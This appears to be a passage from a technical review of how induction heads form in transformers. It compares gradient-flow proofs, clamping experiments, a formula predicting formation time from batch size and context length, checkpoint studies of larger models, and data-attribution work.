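Holding it fixed also makes the previous-token head take much longer to learn. For N = 100, a β₀ of T^(−3/2) is about 1/2,850, and the head then needs about 57 million units of time, compared with about 25,000 in joint training from zero. A higher learning rate in the first stage could make up the difference. Training in stages makes the mathematics manageable, but the resulting time bound doesn't estimate how long ordinary training takes.

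Edelman and colleagues start all weights at the same positive value, so both layers have a gradient at once. However, the first layer's gradient points mainly towards the current token and becomes useful only when the second layer has begun to distinguish matching tokens from others. Their result therefore agrees with that of Muşat and colleagues about the two attention layers, but does not cover the output layer.

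How a model encodes positions can widen the gap between its layers. Muşat and colleagues' model needs only one number for the whole first layer, whereas Bietti and colleagues' model has to learn a separate link for every position. Each link gets a signal only from sequences in which the trigger occurs at the right place.

The groups also measure learning differently. Bietti and colleagues use a recall score rather than a fixed threshold such as 1/2. The score is the share of associations in which the correct partner scores higher than all the others, by any margin. Under exact gradients, any positive α would give perfect recall, even while the first layer's attention is still almost uniform. A matrix can therefore count as learned early by one measure and late by the other.

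### Separate key and query matrices

Bietti et al., Nichani et al. and Muşat et al. all train a single key-query matrix per attention layer. Training separate key and query matrices adds another pair of factors that depend on each other.

The equations for large N show the effect in the simplest case. The following calculation is not in any of these papers. Replace α and β by products of a key strength and a query strength, and start all four strengths at a small value ε. Each strength then grows in proportion to its partner. Once γ is close to 1, the products satisfy

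dβ/dt ≈ β e^α / N² and dα/dt ≈ αβ e^α / N²

Dividing one equation by the other gives α ≈ ε² e^β. The results for different starting values are:

| Start | β reaches 1/2 | α reaches 1/2 | β when α reaches 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged matrices, zero | 0.96 N² | 1.71 N² | 1.0 |
| Separate matrices, ε = 0.1 | 3.9 N² | 5.8 N² | 3.9 |
| Separate matrices, ε = 0.01 | 8.5 N² | 11.3 N² | 8.5 |

The second layer still learns before the first, but it has to become much stronger before the first catches up. The times still grow with N², but they now also depend on the starting values. The order could reverse if the first layer started far enough ahead, with α above about 0.3.

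This calculation assumes that the matrices begin as multiples of the identity, but in practice they begin random. Bietti and colleagues analyze random initialization for a single associative memory. If the memory is a product of two random matrices, the gradient of each factor depends on the embeddings as mapped by the other factor, which are random but not zero. One step on each factor then stores nearly the same associations as one step on a merged matrix, if the residual stream and the head both have enough dimensions. Separate matrices therefore seriously hinder learning mainly when they start very small. Neither calculation shows how long learning takes for narrow heads.

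### The derivations side by side

In the table, "output", "second" and "first" refer to the output layer and the two attention layers.

| Work | Task | Model | Procedure | Order | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | Item-label pairs with new random vectors | Three parameters of a disentangled transformer | Gradient flow on all three from zero | Output, second, first | Order N for the output, N² for the attention layers |
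| Bietti and colleagues | Triggers whose output changes with each sequence | Two layers with frozen embeddings and values | One population gradient step per matrix | Output, second, first (imposed) | Three steps |
| Nichani and colleagues | New transition table per sequence, fixed graph | Two attention tables, fixed output | First layer alone, then second alone | First, second (imposed) | At most order T² log T/(η₁β₀) for the first layer |
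| Edelman and colleagues | New Markov chain per sequence | Linear attention without an output matrix | Gradient steps from equal positive weights | Second, first | Two steps, if the second uses especially informative chains |
| Chen and colleagues | Chains with several parents per token | Several heads, feed-forward layer, second attention layer | Gradient flow | Feed-forward, first, second | Convergence in three phases |
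| *How Transformers Get Rich* | Mixture of a 4-gram and an in-context 2-gram | Two attention layers, no feed-forward networks | Training on the mixed target | Part of the 4-gram, then the induction head | Long plateau, then an abrupt transition |

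## Tests in trained transformers, from small models to language models

The proofs apply to models where each parameter has a known role. In an ordinary transformer, nobody knows in advance which weights will form the induction head. Experimenters therefore control activations during training, vary the training text, or track attention patterns across saved checkpoints.

### Holding parts of the circuit at their ideal values

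For *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer on handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of them as the query. There are 50 characters and five labels, and each character's label changes at random between sequences. Only the prediction for the query counts towards the loss.

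The loss first settled at ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, where the network gave the two labels in the sequence equal probability. The loss then fell suddenly, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The network also handled new characters and new combinations of labels.

To find out which parts cause the sudden drop, the group used a method they call clamping. From the first training step onwards, they fix some activations at the values a perfect circuit would produce, and gradient descent learns the rest. A toy model with three vectors motivates the method:

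L = ½ Σ (a*ᵢ b*ⱼ c*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

Here a*, b* and c* are the targets. If all three vectors must be learned, the loss stays on a plateau and then drops. Fixing c at its target speeds up learning, but the loss still drops abruptly. With b and c both fixed, the loss falls exponentially from the start. The group therefore clamped more and more of the transformer until only smooth curves remained.

When the researchers inserted a trained first layer into a new network, the second layer learned much faster if both networks had started from the same random weights. The second layer has to read the record from the same directions of the residual stream that the first layer writes it to. Those directions depend on the initial weights, so clamping weights would not have worked well.

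The clamps therefore act on activations. On the sequence A 0 B 1 A, where the digits are labels, a perfect first layer would give the second layer the keys A, A, 0 and B for the first four positions. Clamping the matching step puts all of a second-layer head's attention on the correct label. Clamping the copying step uses the head's attention scores for the two labels as those labels' logits. In these runs, the network had only one active second-layer head.

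| Part held at ideal values | Loss curve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a transition of about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention pattern of one first-layer head | Similar |
| First layer | Sharper transition, about 75,000 iterations |
| All matching, in both layers | Smooth exponential |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a transition of about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Closer to exponential |

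Singh and colleagues use these curves to identify three interacting subcircuits. The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second-layer head matches its query against the copied tokens, and the same head copies the label to the output. Earlier explanations of the sudden drop had mostly considered the first two subcircuits.

Measurements on saved checkpoints would not have revealed the distinction. When the group took checkpoints from an ordinary run and gave each one perfect attention, copying also seemed to emerge abruptly. It emerged smoothly only when the network trained with perfect attention from the beginning.

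### How the subcircuits compare with α, β and γ

The three subcircuits match α, β and γ in function, but each contains more than its counterpart. For example, the first-layer and copying subcircuits also have to learn value matrices, which the simplified model omits.

The equations of Muşat and colleagues give similar curves under the same clamps, though neither paper makes this comparison. With perfect attention, the loss is (1 − γ)², which decays smoothly as e^(−4t) under gradient flow. With γ fixed at 1, α and β still depend on each other, so the plateau remains. With a perfect first layer, the time before β grows falls from order N² to order N.

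If the first layer is perfect and γ is 1, only β is left to learn, and the loss is

L = 2N(2N − 1) / (e^β + 2N − 1)²

With two pairs, as in the experiment, this loss starts falling immediately. With 100 pairs, it stays within 10% of its initial value for about 94 units of time, then falls to half that value by time 105. A single parameter can therefore produce a plateau followed by a sudden drop if it acts through a softmax over many positions. The shape of the loss curve is a reasonable test for hidden parts in a five-token sequence, but it could be misleading in a long context.

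The plateau at ln 2 resembles the stage at which γ has learned to output the context average. However, the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output helped early in training and hardly mattered at the end. Some of the early copying may therefore bypass the second layer, so the plateau is weak evidence that the second head's copying comes first.

Adding more characters slowed the learning of the matching subcircuit but not the copying one, and adding more labels did the reverse. Either change delayed the formation of the whole circuit. The simplified model has no counterpart to these effects because it has no fixed set of characters or labels. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary may delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

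### Spare heads

All eight second-layer heads came to behave like induction heads to some extent. Removing the strongest head reduced accuracy to about 98%, and removing any other single head barely changed it. Accuracy was also about 98% when only the strongest head was kept. An experimenter who removed heads one at a time would therefore have wrongly concluded that most of them could not do the task.

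Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each could supply records to several second-layer heads. This redundancy was not necessary, since the network still reached nearly perfect accuracy, somewhat later, when any single second-layer head was the only one active throughout training. A model with one head per layer can therefore represent the solution, but it probably overestimates how long a larger network takes to learn it.

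But forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely. The group suspects that some of these heads normally help with copying.

### A formula for language models

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), moves from artificial tasks to web text. The researchers trained language models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, varying the batch size and context length. They also included six models from Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints. For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the best head's prefix-matching score and took the end of the first segment as the point when induction heads formed.

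For B sequences per batch and C tokens per sequence, the number of training steps before this point is approximately

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Multiplying by the B · C tokens in each step gives the number of training tokens:

574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for example, the heads should start to form after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Larger batches and longer contexts bring this point forward in steps but postpone it in tokens:

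| Change | Steps needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Double the batch size | 23% fewer | 55% more |
| Double the context length | 35% fewer | 30% more |

Predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy because both counts contain the factor B · C. The formula still did well on models left out of the fit, explaining between 77% and 93% of the variance in the logarithm of the step count. The exponents are less certain, since refitting on six configurations with three random seeds each gave 0.47 for batch size instead of 0.37.

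Model size had no significant effect on the step count, although the largest model had about 140 times as many parameters as the smallest. The 95% confidence interval is still consistent with the step count changing by a factor of nearly two over that range. Above 350 million parameters, the evidence comes from four Pythia models that all used the same batch size and context length.

As batch size increased at a fixed number of training tokens, the induction heads kept forming in fewer steps, but the final validation loss improved only up to 64 sequences per batch and then got worse.

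### Repetition and its reliability

Longer contexts also contain more repeated token pairs. To separate repetition from length, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 64 tokens and varied the share of text chunks that contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the attention pattern developed faster and became stronger, but the formation point did not move significantly.

They then measured repetition in two ways. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Of these, only A and E are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

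The researchers generated artificial text from the statistics of natural token pairs and trained 60 models with different combinations of the two values. Induction heads formed when reliability exceeded roughly

0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

Reliability mattered more than frequency. Heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. A likely reason is that copying gives the wrong answer on each unreliable repeat.

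The formula does not carry over to natural text. In the paper's web text, the frequency is about 0.17 and the reliability 0.07 at a context of 64 tokens. Induction heads formed even though the formula requires a reliability of 0.30. They also formed at 1,024 tokens, where the measured reliability is 0.14 and the formula requires 0.21. The artificial text applies the same rates to every token, but in real text the second half of a surname follows the first far more reliably than any particular noun follows "the", and averages over all tokens do not show such differences.

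In a further experiment with fully synthetic text, repetition alone was not enough to produce clear induction heads. If the underlying statistics made each token independent of the one before it, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even at a frequency and reliability of 0.9, although other measures showed some induction-like behaviour. Word-like categories and a Zipfian distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare, mattered only near the boundary where heads begin to form. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only if the text had both properties.

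### Why longer contexts help in one setting and hurt in another

Muşat and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows with the square of the number of pairs, whereas in the language models the number of steps falls as the context gets longer. The results still conflict when time is measured in tokens instead of steps. With a fixed batch size, quadratic growth in steps means cubic growth in tokens, whereas the exponent in the formula is 0.38.

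The settings differ in several ways that could reverse the effect. For example, a language model is scored at every position, not only the last. To estimate how much this matters, suppose the simplified model also answered a query after each pair, always about the latest one. After n pairs, the initial push on β is γ/(2n²). Averaged over all n up to N, it is about 0.82γ/N. For N = 100, this is about 160 times the push from the final query alone, and the wait for β would grow roughly with N instead of N². In this calculation, which is not in either paper, scoring every position weakens the slowdown but does not turn it into a speed-up.

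Repetition could have a larger effect. Every sequence in the simplified task contains exactly one repeated item, whatever the sequence's length. In the web text, the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair rises from about 1.2% at a context length of 64 to 6.3% at 1,024. The experiment with fixed context length found no significant effect of repetition on the formation point, but it compared only a few models, and the trend was towards earlier formation.

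Aoyama and colleagues attribute most of the change in timing to the number of tokens per step. More tokens make each gradient estimate less noisy, so fewer steps are needed. The quadratic law assumes exact gradients, so under it batch size has no effect. Language models are also commonly trained with Adam or a variant, which partly compensates for weak but consistent gradients.

The difficulty of finding the right token among many probably still matters. Aoyama and colleagues cite an associative-recall study by Zucchet and colleagues (2025), in which longer contexts delayed learning, as in the quadratic law. They also saw signs that induction heads formed later at their longest contexts, and they suspect that the benefits of more tokens and repetition level off while retrieval keeps getting harder. If so, their formula applies only before that point. An experiment that varied the number of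 competing tokens while holding repetition and tokens per step constant would test the quadratic law much more directly.

### Formation times in three larger models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracks three models with about a billion active parameters each, using up to ten checkpoints per model. Two are ordinary transformers, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. The third, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward networks for each token. Each test sequence contains a random pair A B among filler tokens and ends with A. A head counts as an induction head if its attention to B is at least 50 times its average attention to the other positions.

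The study also tracked attention sinks, heads that attend to the first token regardless of what that token is. Times are in billions of training tokens, and the corpus names are the paper's.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile | DCLM | DCLM |
| At least three induction heads | about 6 | 23 | 20 |
| Half of all heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| End of training | 300 | 3,048 | 5,117 |

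In the two DCLM models, sinks became the majority 10 to 20 times later than the induction heads appeared, so these are separate events. In Pythia, the first sinks appeared by the same checkpoint as the induction heads, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show which came first.

The dates for the induction heads are upper limits. OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion tokens. Pythia's main series of checkpoints jumps from 1.1 to 6.3 billion, but a separate calibration by Xu shows a head well above the threshold at about 2.1 billion. That is consistent with the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, which puts the start of formation in Pythia at about 0.8 billion. The paper is also inconsistent about the earliest heads. One table has the first of OLMo's final induction heads in place by 2 billion tokens, while the text puts the function's first appearance at about 10 billion. With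 one training run per model and such wide gaps between checkpoints, the difference between 6 and 20 billion tokens is weak evidence about the two corpora.

#### Heads that leave the circuit

By these dates, the number of induction heads had roughly reached its final value, but the set of heads kept changing. Of all the heads that passed the test either at first or at the end of training, only about a third passed both times. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the pattern by the end.

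Xu removed groups of such heads to see whether they still contributed. Removing three Pythia heads that later turned into sinks lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10 percentage points when the heads first formed, but did not lower it at the end of training. One of the OLMoE heads had instead switched to attending to the earlier copy of the current token, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. The final models solved only about 4 to 5% of the test sequences, so this is a large share of their accuracy.

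Xu treats finding the earlier A as a normal step of induction. The position-copying circuit needs a head that attends to the earlier A, but the circuit that matches tokens against records does not. OLMoE may therefore be using position copying as well, though the experiment did not check whether the head passes on a position.

None of the proofs covers this kind of turnover. Musat and colleagues showed that a three-layer model can have competing circuits, but they tested which circuit forms first, not whether another replaces it later.

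### Which training data build the heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads in small Pythia models to individual training sequences. They estimated how giving a sequence z slightly more weight in training would change a head's induction score f:

influence of z ≈ −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

H is an approximate Hessian of the loss, and the gradients are taken only with respect to the head's own weights. The most influential sequences were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, database records and strings of meaningless repeated characters. The top 10% of sequences with positive influence accounted for up to half of the total.

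The researchers tested these estimates directly by retraining models of 14 to 160 million parameters, leaving out or duplicating at most 10% of the sequences during the period in which the heads form. As predicted, leaving out influential sequences delayed the heads' formation and duplicating them sped it up, while the same changes to random sequences had little effect. The scores eventually converged to similar levels, so no small set of sequences was indispensable.

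The apparent conflict with the finding that repetition did not shift the formation point may come from how Chen, Luo and Pan measure formation. They compare head scores during training, and a score that starts rising at the same step but climbs faster also looks like earlier formation.

In-context learning, as Olsson and colleagues measured it, changed together with the induction heads. This is better evidence than timing alone, but repetitive text may also train other components that use the context.

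#### Steady data and a sudden change

The heads formed abruptly, but influential sequences were spread evenly over the steps that Chen, Luo and Pan analysed. Sequences from before, during and after the transition worked about equally well as replacements within it. The induction score kept rising even when training skipped 95% of the sequences in a window. The researchers conclude that the heads form through steady accumulation rather than from a burst of special data.

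The even spread alone is weak evidence. The influence formula has no term for when a sequence occurs, so if one set of weights supplies all the gradients, well-shuffled training data would give an even spread anyway. The replacement experiment is more informative, but it tests where the sequences came from, not when the model needs them.

This result is unsurprising given the growth equations. In the simplified model, the loss drops suddenly even though all sequences are equally informative. Leaving out one unit of training time anywhere on the plateau delays everything after it by exactly one unit, so all the sequences contribute equally to when the loss drops.

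When examples teach different things, the effect of an example can depend on the stage of training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small network that learns the properties of animals and plants. An example about dogs first helps the network with sparrows, because both are animals. Later, when the network is learning to separate mammals from birds, the same example does harm. The paper also reports sudden changes of influence in language models, including for induction patterns. Such changes could occur even if useful sequences were spread evenly through training.

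### Attention patterns are not directions in weight space

None of these studies measures whether a language model's weights move in a low-dimensional subspace while its induction heads form. Singh and colleagues found three subcircuits, but each contains many weights that could move in independent directions. The prefix-matching scores of Aoyama and colleagues describe attention rather than weights. Chen, Luo and Pan restrict their calculation to one head's weights but don't examine which directions those weights move in.

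Xu comes closest, with an exploratory comparison of heads' outputs and weights. Heads with more varied outputs tended to have output matrices whose strength was spread over more directions, with a rank correlation of 0.32 across 640 heads. The weight measures did not predict which heads performed induction. According to Xu, a companion study of the singular values of weight trajectories found characteristic changes at about the time new abilities appear. Such changes can show when an ability appears, but they do not show that a few fixed directions are enough to build the head.

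The number of dimensions training uses is the number of independent matrices one has to add together to describe the weight change during training, which can differ from the rank of a weight matrix. In the simplified model, the whole first layer can change along the single direction α₃, yet the matrix αM has full rank for any nonzero α. In a language model, one could compare the weight changes between closely spaced checkpoints with directions chosen beforehand, then train a copy of the model in those directions alone and see whether the heads still form.
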